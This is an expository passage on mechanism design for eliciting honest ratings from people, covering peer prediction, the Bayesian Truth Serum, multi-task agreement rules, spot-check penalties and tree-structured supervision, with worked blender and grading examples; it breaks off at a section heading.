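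Paying raters only when they agree costs less here than the logarithmic rule. Payments of $8.75 when two raters agree on "good" and $16.25 when they agree on "bad" also make a rater's expected pay a dollar higher for looking than for not looking, at an average cost of $6.69 per honest rating. That is still a lot for a dollar's worth of effort, because one buyer's experience is a weak predictor of another's.

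Systems that pay in points can avoid the expense. With at least three raters, the system can take each rater's payment and subtract that of another rater whose result they can't influence. The payments then add up to zero and the incentives don't change. But honest raters also earn zero on average, so people need another reason to take part.

### When everyone says "good"

The blender payments also show the method's main weakness. If all raters say "good" without trying the blender, each earns −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. A lone rater who switches to "bad" earns −0.62, so nobody has a reason to switch. With the multiplier of 42, each rater makes about $12 more than when everyone is honest, and also saves the dollar's worth of time it takes to try the blender.

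The plumber payments have the same problem. Honest clients earn about $1.40 on average, but they would earn $1.54 each if they always said "good" and $2.62 each if they always said "bad".

Jurca and Faltings show that every such scheme for two-valued ratings has two uninformative equilibria if it compares each report with just one other, and that at least one of them pays more than honesty. These equilibria exist because the system has to pay more for agreement than for disagreement to make honesty worthwhile. Miller and colleagues point out that raters can't all earn more by colluding if the payments add up to zero. Raters can still collude to avoid the work, however.

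Jurca and Faltings propose comparing each report with at least three others and rewarding near-agreement instead of complete agreement. Even good plumbers sometimes do bad work, so honest reports should disagree a little. In the plumber example with four clients, a report of "bad" earns $12.37 if exactly one of the other three says "good", and a report of "good" earns $6.29 if exactly two of the others say "good". A client who contradicts three unanimous others gets a token amount, and all other combinations earn nothing. If everyone always says "good", they all get nothing, and any one of them could collect the token amount by saying "bad", so the arrangement isn't stable.

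They prove that such payments exist for any group of four or more raters, but not for smaller groups. Honesty is then the only equilibrium in which all raters follow the same fixed strategy. This costs about $1.82 per honest report. A cheaper version allows the uninformative equilibria but pays raters slightly less in them than they would earn by being honest. It costs about $1.30 per honest report, less than the scheme with one reference report, because comparing each report with three others lets the system target rewards better.

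The more expensive version would be hard to defend to the people it pays. After good work, there is a 70 percent chance that the other three clients also say "good", in which case an honest client gets nothing. Overall, more than three-quarters of honest reports earn nothing or only the token amount. Miller and colleagues worry that honest raters who lose points through bad luck will blame their honesty, and these payments would give them many occasions to do so.

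The designs also depend on how well raters can coordinate. If raters can assign roles in advance, with some always saying "good" and others always saying "bad", no payments make honesty the only equilibrium, although Jurca and Faltings's payments can still make such arrangements unattractive to some participants. If raters can discuss their reports after examining the item, no payments can ensure honesty. A rater who knows what the others will report also knows how much "good" and "bad" will each pay, and will choose the one that pays more regardless of what they saw.

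Jurca and Faltings consider only raters who follow fixed strategies. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, also allow raters to choose their reports partly at random. They identify every equilibrium of the original method for two-valued signals, then choose the scoring rule so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which reports carry information. They then modify the method to compare each report with those of all the other raters, which makes honesty pay more than the uninformative equilibria too. Their result requires one signal to be more common than the other, because otherwise a group that always reports the opposite of what it sees would look exactly like an honest one.

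### Asking for a forecast as well

All of these designs require the system to know the probabilities in advance. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, removes this requirement by asking each rater for a forecast as well as a rating. The forecast states what share of the other raters will give each answer. If $x_k$ is the share of raters who gave answer $k$ and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts of that share, a rater who answered $k$ and forecast the shares $y_j$ earns

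$$\ln\frac{x_k}{\bar y_k}+\sum_j x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{x_j}.$$

The second part rewards accurate forecasts. The first rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the raters collectively expected.

Suppose a large crowd rates the blender honestly. Those who had a bad experience forecast that 46 percent of ratings will be "bad", and those who had a good experience forecast 29 percent.

| | If the blender is bad | If the blender is good |
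|---|---|---|
| Actual share saying "bad" | 55% | 15% |
| Mean forecast of that share | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| First part of the score for saying "bad" | 0.38 | −0.73 |
| First part of the score for saying "good" | −0.30 | 0.22 |

A buyer with a bad experience thinks there is a 79 percent chance that the blender is bad. Saying "bad" therefore earns 0.15 on average, and saying "good" earns −0.19. After a good experience, the figures are −0.34 for "bad" and 0.04 for "good". Honest ratings earn more in both cases, and the system doesn't need data on how many blenders are bad.

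This works because people who have had an experience expect it to be more common than other people do. Someone with a bad blender thinks buyers with good ones underestimate the number of complaints, and so expects "bad" to be surprisingly common. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) shows that the scheme essentially pays raters for the information their answer gives about the crowd beyond what a random peer's answer already gives.

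With the two parts weighted equally, as in the formula, the scores across a large crowd always add up to zero. A crowd that gives one answer without looking therefore earns as much as an honest crowd. This is better than the original method, which pays the crowd that doesn't look more than the honest one, but raters can still save themselves work by not looking.

### Groups of three

The guarantee for the Bayesian Truth Serum holds only for large groups, and the required size depends on the raters' beliefs, which the system has no access to. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three raters. The item has a 70 percent chance of being a type that gives 80 percent of people a good experience, and a 30 percent chance of being a type that gives only 10 percent a good one. If the other two raters are honest, a rater with a good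 experience expects a score of −0.45 for reporting it and 0.30 for reporting a bad one. A rater who forecasts a share of 0 or 100 percent can also face an unlimited loss.

Their own version works for three or more raters, if each rating has only two possible values. To score Ann's rating, the system takes Bob's forecast of the percentage of people who will say "good". It raises that forecast if Ann said "good" and lowers it if she said "bad", by either the forecast itself or its distance from 100 percent, whichever is smaller. It then scores the adjusted forecast against Carol's rating, using a quadratic scoring rule that runs from 0 to 1. Ann gets a second score for her own forecast, which the system compares with Carol's rating using the same rule.

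Suppose Ann and Carol had good experiences and Bob had a bad one. Bob forecasts 0.339, and Ann's "good" rating raises that to 0.678. Since Carol also says "good", Ann earns 0.896 for the adjusted forecast. She earns another 0.944 for her own forecast of 0.764, for a total of 1.84.

If Ann knew Bob's experience as well as her own, a good experience of her own would lead her to put the probability that Carol says "good" at 0.664, above Bob's forecast, and a bad one would lead her to put it below. An honest rating always moves Bob's forecast closer to that belief than a false one would. Under the quadratic rule, a closer forecast has a higher expected score, so Ann should be honest. Before she knows what the others reported, she expects a score of 0.79 from an honest "good" and 0.66 from a false "bad", not counting the score for her own forecast.

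But the uninformative equilibrium again pays more. If all three raters say "good" and forecast that everyone will, each gets the maximum score of 2, while honest raters average about 1.6. With at least four raters, Witkowski and Parkes can fix the total budget by leaving out one rater at random and giving that person whatever the others don't earn. Honest raters then earn at least as much on average as those in any other equilibrium, but raters who agree to say "good" still avoid the effort of evaluating what they rate.

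| Scheme | What raters report | What the system must know | Fewest raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction with one reference rater | A rating | How common each type is, and how often it gives each signal | 2 |
| Payments for near-agreement | A two-valued rating | The same | 4 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | A rating and a forecast | Neither | Many, but the number is unknown |
| Three-rater version | A two-valued rating and a forecast | Neither | 3 |

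All four schemes require raters to start with the same beliefs about the item. Witkowski and Parkes have another version that drops this condition, but it needs a forecast from each rater both before and after they try the item. That is possible for a hotel guest but not for someone who already has an opinion. They also cite a 2011 result by Jurca and Faltings that no system can guarantee honesty if it collects only raters' answers and has no information about their beliefs. This is why these schemes require a forecast, though schemes that compare raters across many items don't need one.

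Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 such schemes, thinks the main obstacle to using them is their complexity, since incentives don't work on people who can't tell how their reports affect their rewards. Miller and colleagues argue that raters need only trust the system, and propose having independent experts or auditors vouch for it. That seems optimistic, because honest raters often lose points under this method. In one laboratory test that Kong and colleagues describe, people were honest more often when they were paid a flat fee.

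### When the raters are also competing

Some conferences require people who submit papers to review other submissions. If the conference accepts a fixed number of papers by average grade, reviewers can improve their own papers' chances by giving a zero to every paper they review. Several selection methods prevent this by ensuring that reviewers' evaluations can't affect their own chances. Lyon, Lev and Mattei object in *PeerBTS* (2026) that this also removes any reason to read the papers carefully.

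Proponents argue that no method can reward both honesty and effort if it treats all reviewers alike and collects only their evaluations. For honesty to be best for reviewers whatever they think of the papers, their chance of selection cannot depend on the evaluation they submit. Otherwise, a reviewer whose honest opinion lowered that chance would gain by lying. But if the chance is always the same, a random evaluation is as good for the reviewer as a careful one, and takes less time.

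The argument is convincing if honesty must be a reviewer's best strategy whatever the other reviewers do. Lyon and colleagues also apply it to methods in which honesty is only a Nash equilibrium. That seems too strong, because the argument assumes that reviewers' opinions of a paper are unrelated, and peer prediction relies on their being related. Miller and colleagues can reward effort from a single rating because their system knows the probabilities in advance. For raters who dislike risk, they suggest paying in lottery tickets, and the prize could be a place at a conference. A more accurate conclusion is that the organizers need either to know the probabilities in advance or to have a second report.

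Under PeerBTS, reviewers say which papers they approve of and also forecast what share of the other reviewers will approve of each one. An existing selection method uses the approvals to fill most of the places. A lottery fills the rest, and a reviewer's chances in it depend on their scores under Witkowski and Parkes's three-rater scheme.

Because the two selections are separate, one person can win both and leave a place empty. Lyon and colleagues accept this because giving the place to the next-best forecaster would create a new reason to lie. Suppose there is one place for quality and one for forecasting. Candidate 1 leads on quality, candidate 2 leads on forecasting, and candidate 3 is a close second on forecasting. Candidate 3 might get candidate 2's paper selected for quality by overrating it, and would then take the forecasting place.

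In simulations, the lottery rewarded accurate forecasters only about 20 percent more than random ones, even with settings chosen to make the difference large. Giving more places to the lottery also meant selecting fewer of the best papers, so Lyon and colleagues recommend reserving only a few places for it. They acknowledge that the scores reward reviewers for going along with the others, whether or not the others are honest, but expect that reviewers will still have to read a paper to predict what others will say about it.

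In a pilot at a workshop with 53 submissions and 60 reviewers, each reviewer forecast the average final scores of six papers. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.69 points on a five-point scale, which Lyon and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers can make accurate forecasts with effort. But they don't compare this error with the error from guessing a typical score for every paper. The reviewers also made their forecasts while writing brief first assessments, before the full reviews. If a quick look is enough to forecast the final score, paying for forecasts gives reviewers little reason to read the rest of the paper.

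## Comparing raters across many items

When two raters both call a blender good, they may have tried it, or they may say "good" about everything. Their ratings of other blenders can distinguish these cases. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) used this idea in a payment rule in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*. The rule needs only ratings and no advance knowledge of probabilities. It pays raters for agreeing on an item they both rated, then subtracts an amount based on how often they would agree anyway, given their ratings of other items.

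### Subtracting the agreement that comes from habit

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends the rule and gives an example like this one. Ann rates blenders A and B, and Bob rates B, C and D. Both say "good" about B, which earns each of them 1. To work out the deduction, the system compares Ann's rating of A with Bob's ratings of C and D. These are different blenders, so any match comes from habit or luck. If Ann said "bad" about A, and Bob said "bad" about C and "good" about D, they match in half of these comparisons and each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both had said "good" about everything, each would earn 1 − 1 = 0.

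In the earlier blender example, 65 percent of buyers have a good experience and 35 percent a bad one. Two honest buyers' ratings match with probability 0.625 if they bought the same blender and $0.65^2+0.35^2=0.545$ if they bought different ones, so honest raters earn 0.625 − 0.545 = 0.08 on average. Raters who always say "good", or who say it at random 65 percent of the time, earn nothing on average because they match equally often on shared and on different blenders.

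To cover a dollar's worth of effort, the system has to multiply these payments by 12.5. If it also adds a fixed fee of $12.50 so that nobody owes money, the average payment is $13.50 per honest rating, about half the cost of the logarithmic rule in the same example. Raters who all say "good" without looking now earn a dollar less than honest raters instead of more.

The payment depends on how accurate the raters are and how varied the items are. Suppose a share $h$ of the items are good, one rater judges items correctly with probability $p$, and the other with probability $q$. The average payment is then

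$$2(2p-1)(2q-1)\,h(1-h).$$

A rater's expected payment grows with their own accuracy as long as the other rater does better than chance, so the rule rewards effort. If both raters are right 90 percent of the time, each earns 0.32 on average when half the items are good, but only 0.06 when 95 percent are good. The first assignments in the CrowdGrader class, where many submissions deserved full marks, would have been a hard case for this rule.

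### What Dasgupta and Ghosh prove

Careful, honest rating is a Nash equilibrium under this rule if three conditions hold. Everyone who makes an effort must be right more than half the time, the system must use each of a rater's reports equally often in the deductions, and no rater can expect a less accurate partner than usual on any item. Raters may differ in ability, and the system needs no information about who is good at rating.

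Dasgupta and Ghosh also prove that no other equilibrium pays any rater more than honest reporting does, provided that raters treat all their items alike. Raters who all report the opposite of what they see earn the same as honest raters, but they have to coordinate to do it. The assumption that raters treat items alike is a more serious limitation, because raters who can see a brand name or the length of an essay could agree to base their ratings on that alone, and the rule would pay them for it.

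The system also has to hide which items will count as shared. Otherwise Ann and Bob could both rate the shared blender "good", while Ann rates all the others "good" and Bob rates them "bad". Their ratings would match on the shared blender and never match on different blenders, so each would earn 1, the highest possible payment, without trying any of the blenders.

There are still equilibria in which nobody makes an effort. If everyone else is guessing, a careful rater also earns zero on average, so nobody has a reason to be careful. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a few trusted raters solve this problem, even if the system can't identify them. As long as there is some chance that a rater's partner is trustworthy, careful rating earns something on average and guessing earns nothing. They stress that this chance can be arbitrarily small, but the payments then have to be very large. With a 1 percent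 chance of a trusted partner, a lone careful rater in the blender example earns an average of 0.0008, so the multiplier needed to cover a dollar's worth of effort is 1,250 instead of 12.5.

### More than two possible answers

The rule can fail when raters choose from more than two answers. Suppose graders mark essays as fail, weak or strong, and give these marks 20, 30 and 50 percent of the time. The table gives invented figures for how much more often each pair of marks occurs when two graders read the same essay than when they read different ones.

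| | Fail | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Weak | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.07 |
| Strong | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.15 |

Honest graders earn 0.26, the sum of the diagonal. But a grader who thinks an essay should fail also has reason to expect the other grader to call it weak. If both report "weak" whenever they think an essay should fail, they match in those cases too and earn 0.30.

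Shnayder and colleagues prove that when the relationship between two raters' signals is symmetric, the original rule makes honesty the best-paid strategy only if one rater seeing an answer makes it less likely that the other saw any different answer. This condition is plausible for a question such as whether an animal swims, flies or walks, but not for grades. In 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions from 17 online courses, it held for about a third of the questions with three possible scores and for none of those with more.

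Their solution, called Correlated Agreement, is to count two answers as agreeing whenever the pair occurs more often on the same item than on different items. In the table, fail and weak then count as a match, and honest graders earn the sum of all the positive numbers, 0.30. The proof that nobody can do better is short. Write $\Delta_{ij}$ for the number in row $i$ and column $j$, and let $S(i,j)$ be 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If two raters who see $i$ and $j$ report $F_i$ and $G_j$, they earn an average of

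$$\sum_{i,j}\Delta_{ij}\,S(F_i,G_j).$$

Since $S$ is always 0 or 1, this is at most the sum of the positive entries, which is what honest raters get. A rater who gives the same answer whatever they see earns zero, because each row and column of the table adds up to zero.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for two answers. Honest raters earn more than anyone who ignores what they see, but other strategies may tie with honesty. Graders who report "weak" for failing essays still earn 0.30, so merging the two marks neither raises nor lowers their pay. In roughly half of the 104 questions, some scores were interchangeable in this way. Shnayder and colleagues prove that for some patterns of signals, no payment rule of this type can make honesty strictly better than every such alternative, even if the system knows all the probabilities.

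### Paying more for rare agreement

Both rules require each rater to evaluate at least two items, and many customers review only one. Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2018), in *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations*, propose a rule that works even then, as long as the site has many items in total. It pays raters only when they agree, and pays more for agreeing on an answer that pairs of raters rarely agree on. If two raters both give answer $y$ on a share $f(y)$ of items, agreeing on $y$ earns

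$$\frac{K}{\sqrt{f(y)}},$$

where $K$ is a constant that sets the overall level of pay. The system calculates $f(y)$ for each rater from items that the rater didn't evaluate, so that nobody can influence their own rate.

Two honest buyers of the same blender both say "good" 46.25 percent of the time and both say "bad" 16.25 percent of the time. With $K=1$, agreeing on "good" earns about 1.47 and agreeing on "bad" earns about 2.48. After a good experience, a buyer thinks there is a 71 percent chance that another buyer will say "good", so an honest report earns 1.05 on average and a false one earns 0.72. After a bad experience, an honest report earns 1.15 and a false one 0.79.

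The square root is what makes this work in general. Let $P(y,z)$ be the probability that one honest rater sees $y$ and another sees $z$. A rater who has seen $y$ does at least as well by reporting it as by reporting $z$ whenever

$$P(y,z)\le\sqrt{P(y,y)\,P(z,z)}.$$

This is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products. It holds whenever the raters' signals about an item are independent draws from the same distribution. In the blender example, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is 0.27.

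If everyone always says "good", the share of agreements on "good" is 1 and each rater earns 1. Honest raters earn 1.08. The difference and the cost are both almost the same as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. To make an honest crowd a dollar better off than one that doesn't look at the items, $K$ has to be about 12, and the average payment is $13.02.

Kamble and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium once the number of items is large enough. They compare it only with other equilibria in which all raters use the same strategy. Raters earn at most slightly more in these than by being honest, and any advantage shrinks toward zero as the number of items grows. Raters can earn more in some equilibria where they behave differently on different items. If everyone who rates a particular blender agrees to call it bad, but all raters are honest about everything else, those who rate that blender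 earn 2.48 each instead of 1.08. With many items on the site, their agreement barely changes the rate for "bad". Strangers on a review site would find this hard to arrange, but it might be easier for classmates who grade the same submission.

The proof also assumes that any two raters are equally likely to have a given experience with an item. This is reasonable for questions such as whether a handyman arrived on time, but not for films, because an action fan's reaction is a poor guide to what a drama fan will think. Kamble and colleagues suggest asking people which kind of film they prefer and comparing only those with similar tastes. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule allows raters to differ in accuracy but assumes that every item has a correct answer.

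### The peer truth serum

The original form of peer prediction assumes that raters start with the same beliefs and revise them in the same way after examining an item. The second assumption is hard to defend, because one buyer with a faulty blender may conclude that the brand is terrible while another blames bad luck. In *Peer Truth Serum*, Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) keep the shared starting beliefs but let raters revise them privately and differently.

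In this scheme, raters report in rounds and the system publishes the distribution of all reports so far. A rater whose answer matches that of another rater in the same round earns an amount inversely proportional to the answer's published share. If 65 percent of past reports say "good" and 35 percent say "bad", matching on "good" earns 1/0.65 = 1.54 and matching on "bad" earns 1/0.35 = 2.86. Suppose a buyer who had a bad experience thinks the other rater will say "bad" with probability $b$. An honest report earns $b/0.35$ on average and a false one earns $(1-b)/0.65$, so honesty is better whenever $b$ is above 0.35, whether it is 0.36 or 0.9. With more than two answers, the probability of the answer that matches the rater's experience has to rise by a larger factor than that of any other answer for honesty to be better.

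The scheme still requires raters' starting beliefs to be close to the published distribution. The buyers who know that 80 percent of the brand's blenders are good would again do better to hide a bad experience, because even after one they expect 66 percent of reports to be "good", which is above the published 65 percent. This error partly corrects itself. Their false reports push the published share toward its true value of 77 percent, and once the share passes 66 percent, honesty is again their best strategy.

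The table compares average payments in the blender example. The third column is for a rater who makes the best possible guess without trying the blender.

| Rule | Everyone honest | One rater guesses, others honest | Everyone says "good" | Everyone says "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement minus habit | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Square-root rule | 1.08 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
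| Peer truth serum, published shares of 65% and 35% | 1.18 | 1 | 1.54 | 2.86 |

The peer truth serum gives a rater who is alone in guessing a good reason to examine the item. But if a crowd of raters all switch to reporting "bad", they earn far more than an honest crowd until the published distribution reflects the switch. If the distribution were calculated from the crowd's current reports, each of them would earn 1.

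### How many items two raters must share

Correlated Agreement can work with two raters and three items if the system starts with data on which answers tend to occur together. If it has to estimate this from the ratings, two raters may have to evaluate many items. In Shnayder and colleagues' proof, that number grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so a five-point scale needs about 16 times as many items as a choice between good and bad.

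Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, ask how few items are enough when the system knows nothing about the probabilities. They require the average payment to be zero when two raters' reports are unrelated, and never to rise when either rater distorts their reports. They prove that with a fixed number of three or fewer shared items, only rules whose average payment is always zero meet these conditions.

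Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule needs only three items because it assumes that honest raters agree more often than chance. For two answers, its average payment is twice the determinant

$$P(\text{good},\text{good})\,P(\text{bad},\text{bad})-P(\text{good},\text{bad})\,P(\text{bad},\text{good}),$$

which is 0.04 in the blender example. If honest raters tended to disagree, the determinant would be negative and one of them could gain by reversing their reports. Squaring it removes this problem but takes more items. The average payment from $k$ items is a polynomial in these probabilities, with a degree of at most $k$. Aznag and colleagues show that in the two-answer case, any such polynomial that meets their conditions must be divisible by the square of the determinant, which has degree 4.

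Kong proposed the rule that pays the squared determinant. With two possible answers and four or five shared items, it is the only rule that meets the conditions, apart from changes of scale. With six items, other rules also meet them. In the best four-item version, two raters earn 8/3 each if they both say "good" about two items and both say "bad" about the other two. They earn the same if they disagree on all four items and each says "good" about two of them. They lose 4/3 each if each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs once, and otherwise get nothing.

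These payments are very noisy. In the blender example, honest raters get nothing about 90 percent of the time, and their average payment for all four blenders is 0.026. To compensate them for $4 of effort, the system would have to multiply the payments by 156, and a pair of raters could then win $417 each or lose $208 each. Using more items reduces the noise. Aznag and colleagues also reduce it slightly by sometimes using five items and stopping early once the remaining answers can't change the payment.

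Another rule needs at most three items on average but has no upper limit. When a rater's first two reports match and the other rater's do too, the system keeps asking for ratings until the first rater repeats that answer. Letting the number of items vary is dangerous here because the payment grows with the number of questions, so the first rater can earn more by avoiding that answer. The analysis of all these rules assumes that raters use the same strategy on every item, but Frongillo proved that honesty remains optimal under the determinant rule without this assumption.

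### Whether careful raters earn more

A payment scheme can reward honesty on average and still pay individual raters unfairly. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, point out that giving a student an 80 percent chance of an A and a 20 percent chance of an F is not the same as giving the student a B. They ask how closely the payment each rater actually receives tracks the quality of that rater's work.

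The blender example suggests that pay may not track a rater's accuracy very closely. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, when the other raters are honest, a careful rater earns on average 0.08 more per shared blender than someone who always says "good". But if the system bases each deduction on a single comparison, every payment is −1, 0 or 1, and the careful rater has only about a 60 percent chance of being ahead after 20 shared blenders. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 400 shared blenders. Pay also depends on the partner's accuracy. When half the items are good, a rater who is right 90 percent of the time earns 0.32 with an equally accurate partner but only 0.08 with one who is right 60 percent of the time.

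Burrell and Schoenebeck tested several rules on simulated classes in which each student graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. They also used 10,857 peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. They first assumed that all students graded honestly and checked whether the best graders received the highest payments. Most of the rules did worse than simple baselines, such as penalizing students for the squared distance between their grades and the consensus, which is CrowdGrader's basic idea. Kong's determinant rule would have paid every student zero without major changes to the setting, because it needs at least twice as many shared items as possible answers, or 22 submissions for an 11-point scale.

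They then measured how much students could gain by misreporting. The rules that tracked quality best were also easy to exploit, so a teacher who wants fair marks for grading may have to accept weaker protection against dishonesty. In some cases, adding a statistical model that estimates each grader's bias and reliability improved both fairness and resistance to misreporting. The rules that best balanced the two used such a model.

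The simulations support the finding about fairness more strongly than the real grades do. In the Northwestern data, the "true" grade was sometimes the instructor's, but sometimes an algorithm had calculated it partly from the peer grades, which may favor rules that reward closeness to the consensus. The simulations avoid this problem because the researchers set the true grades, but they depend on assumptions about how students make mistakes.

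### Paying for rankings

Rewarding raters simply for agreeing fails for scores because some scores are more popular than others, but it can work when raters compare items. If nobody has a reason to favor film A over film B before watching them, "A is better" and "B is better" are equally popular answers. A viewer who prefers A should then expect another viewer to be more likely to prefer A than B.

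In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) use this to pay for rankings. The system compares a rater's ranking with another randomly chosen rater's and pays for each pair of items that both put in the same order. If one viewer ranks three films A, B, C and the other ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two of the three pairs. The method also works for lists of the top few items and for raters who rank different but overlapping sets.

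The guarantee requires that the items look alike in advance, that raters don't favor any item because of its label, and that each rater is more likely to see two items in their true order than in the reverse order. Some raters can be more accurate than others. If the other raters are honest, an honest ranking is at least as likely as any false one to earn any given amount or more. This is a stronger guarantee than a higher average, because it makes honesty best even for people who dislike risk or who only want to earn enough to pass a course.

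Raters can still earn the maximum without evaluating the items if they all rank them alphabetically or by submission number. Chen and colleagues prove that honest rating earns the most overall only when raters can't coordinate on such labels, so a conference would have to show each reviewer the papers in a different order and without common identifiers. The assumption that items look alike in advance may also fail. A reviewer who finds a famous team's paper weak may still expect others to rank it highly, and would then earn more by ranking it highly too.

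In experiments on simulated rankings and real rankings of sushi, honest raters tended to earn more than other raters, and payments responded more strongly to the quality of a ranking than under the other rules tested. Ranking a few items therefore seems a promising way to avoid some of the noise in payments for scores, although a ranking doesn't show whether even the best item is good.

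## The case for checking a sample of ratings

Raters who agree with one another may all be wrong. A trusted evaluation from outside the group can expose this, but it takes an expert's time, so a supervisor can usually check only some of the ratings. The number of checks needed depends on how much effort careful rating takes and on how much raters lose when a check contradicts their rating.

### How many raters to check

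In their 2017 paper on truthful evaluations, de Alfaro and colleagues treat care as a choice of error rate. A rater who wants to be wrong with probability $e$ on each task pays a cost $f(e)$ in time and effort. The cost rises as $e$ falls, and rises faster the closer $e$ gets to zero. Each rater has $k$ tasks. The supervisor picks some raters at random and redoes one task of each, so a rater faces a check with probability $p$ and loses $C$ if the checked answer is wrong. The rater's total expected loss is

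$$L(e)=k f(e)+e\,p\,C.$$

A rater who becomes slightly more careless saves effort on all $k$ tasks but raises the expected penalty. The two effects balance where $-kf'(e)=pC$. To keep the error rate below a threshold $\varepsilon$, the supervisor therefore needs

$$p>\frac{-f'(\varepsilon)\,k}{C}.$$

The slope $f'$ is negative, so the right side is positive. The right side doesn't depend on the number of raters, so the supervisor has to check the same share of them whatever the size of the crowd. Doubling the number of raters therefore doubles the supervisor's work.

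Suppose working at error rate $e$ costs a rater $f(e)=0.1/e$ per task, the threshold is 10 percent and each rater has five tasks. Working at a 10 percent error rate then costs 1 per task, or 5 in all. The slope of $f$ there is −10, so with five tasks $pC$ has to exceed 50. If the penalty $C$ is 62.5, the supervisor must check more than 80 percent of raters, or over 8,000 in a crowd of 10,000.

A larger penalty would reduce the number of checks needed. *Deep Bayesian Trust* (Goel and Faltings, 2018) compares this to ticket inspections on public transport, where rare inspections deter people only if the fine is high. With a penalty of 5,000, just over 100 checks would be enough. But careful raters are still wrong one time in ten, so a few of them would lose a thousand times what their effort cost.

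The supervisor can also save work by evaluating an item that several people have rated, since one trusted evaluation is enough to check them all. If the system divides the 10,000 raters into 2,000 groups of five and gives each group one item in common, 1,600 evaluations cover 8,000 raters. The raters must not be able to find out which item their group shares. If the system has already assigned the items some other way, finding the smallest set of items that covers every rater is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that works in all cases. De Alfaro and colleagues give a simple method that selects at most $k$ times as many items as the smallest set contains.

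Their earlier work on peer grading includes a method for classes. If the instructor hasn't graded a submission, each student's grade for it is scored against classmates' grades. Suppose everyone gives a 10 to a submission that deserves a 6, and the instructor grades half of all submissions. A student who knows the true quality does best by giving an 8, halfway between the two. If everyone gives an 8, the best grade to give becomes 7, then 6.5, and the grades approach the true one.

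Grading takes students time, so the instructor has to check often enough to make the effort worthwhile. De Alfaro and colleagues consider a class of 100 in which each student grades five submissions at five minutes each, grading counts for 25 percent of the mark, and another hour on one's own homework raises its grade by a point. They calculate that the instructor can keep typical errors within one point by grading 13 submissions. This seems too few, because the calculation compares the time for one review with a grading mark that covers all five. A student who skips all five reviews saves 25 minutes, which is worth 0.31 points if spent on homework. Guessing grades that are each off by one point loses the student only 0.25 points, even if the instructor grades everything. Checks can deter larger errors in this class, since students lose up to a full point for guesses that are off by two.

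### A tree of raters

De Alfaro and colleagues arrange the raters in a tree to keep the supervisor's work from growing. The supervisor checks five raters, each of them checks five more, and so on down. Everyone does the same job of rating five items. Each rater shares one item with their superior, the rater above them, but doesn't know which one. If their answers differ, the lower rater loses $C$. The superior loses nothing from that comparison but faces a similar one with the next rater up.

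The system builds the tree from the bottom. It gives each rater on the lowest level five items, picks one at random, and assigns that item to the rater above as well. The rater above therefore gets five items, each from a different rater. In a large tree, about a fifth of the raters are above the lowest level, so about a fifth of all ratings are second opinions. This duplication wastes little effort if each item needs several ratings anyway.

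The obvious worry is that superiors make mistakes too. Suppose there are two possible answers, the rater's error rate is $e_u$ and the superior's is $e_w$. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the rater's expected loss is

$$k f(e_u)+C\big[e_u(1-e_w)+(1-e_u)e_w\big].$$

The rater's best error rate now satisfies $-kf'(e_u)=(1-2e_w)C$, so a superior's mistakes reduce effort just as a smaller penalty would. If the superior is wrong 10 percent of the time, the effect is the same as cutting the penalty by 20 percent. With more than two possible answers, the incentive is at least as strong, because the rater and the superior may disagree even when both are wrong.

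De Alfaro and colleagues prove that everyone's error rate stays below $\varepsilon$ in every Nash equilibrium if $\varepsilon$ is less than one half and

$$C\ge\frac{f'(\varepsilon)\,k}{2\varepsilon-1}.$$

Both the numerator and the denominator are negative, so the required penalty is positive. The proof works down the tree by induction. The supervisor's error rate is below $\varepsilon$ by assumption. Now take any rater whose superior has an error rate below $\varepsilon$. The penalty keeps more than a share $1-2\varepsilon$ of its force, so

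$$-kf'(e_u)>(1-2\varepsilon)C\ge-kf'(\varepsilon).$$

A little more carelessness therefore saves more at $e_u$ than at $\varepsilon$. Since that saving shrinks as the error rate rises, $e_u$ must be below $\varepsilon$. This rater is therefore careful enough to supervise the level below, where the same argument applies. The tree has no uninformative equilibrium because the raters at the top answer to someone who won't take part in one.

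In the example, the formula gives a penalty of 50/0.8 = 62.5. The supervisor checks five tasks, whether the crowd has 10,000 raters or a million. With the same penalty, checking raters directly takes more than 8,000 checks, or 1,600 when raters share items. The table shows the error rates that raters choose in a tree of 10,000 when there are two possible answers and the supervisor is always right.

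| Level | Raters | Error rate | Chance of a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 25 | 9.9% | 17.0% |
| 3 | 125 | 9.98% | 17.9% |
| 4 to 6 | 9,845 | just under 10% | 18.0% |

The error rate rises slightly from level to level but never reaches 10 percent. With a penalty of 50, it would settle at about 11.4 percent. With a penalty of 10, it would be 22 percent at the first level and pass 50 percent, the rate from guessing, at the fifth.

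### What raters must know about their place

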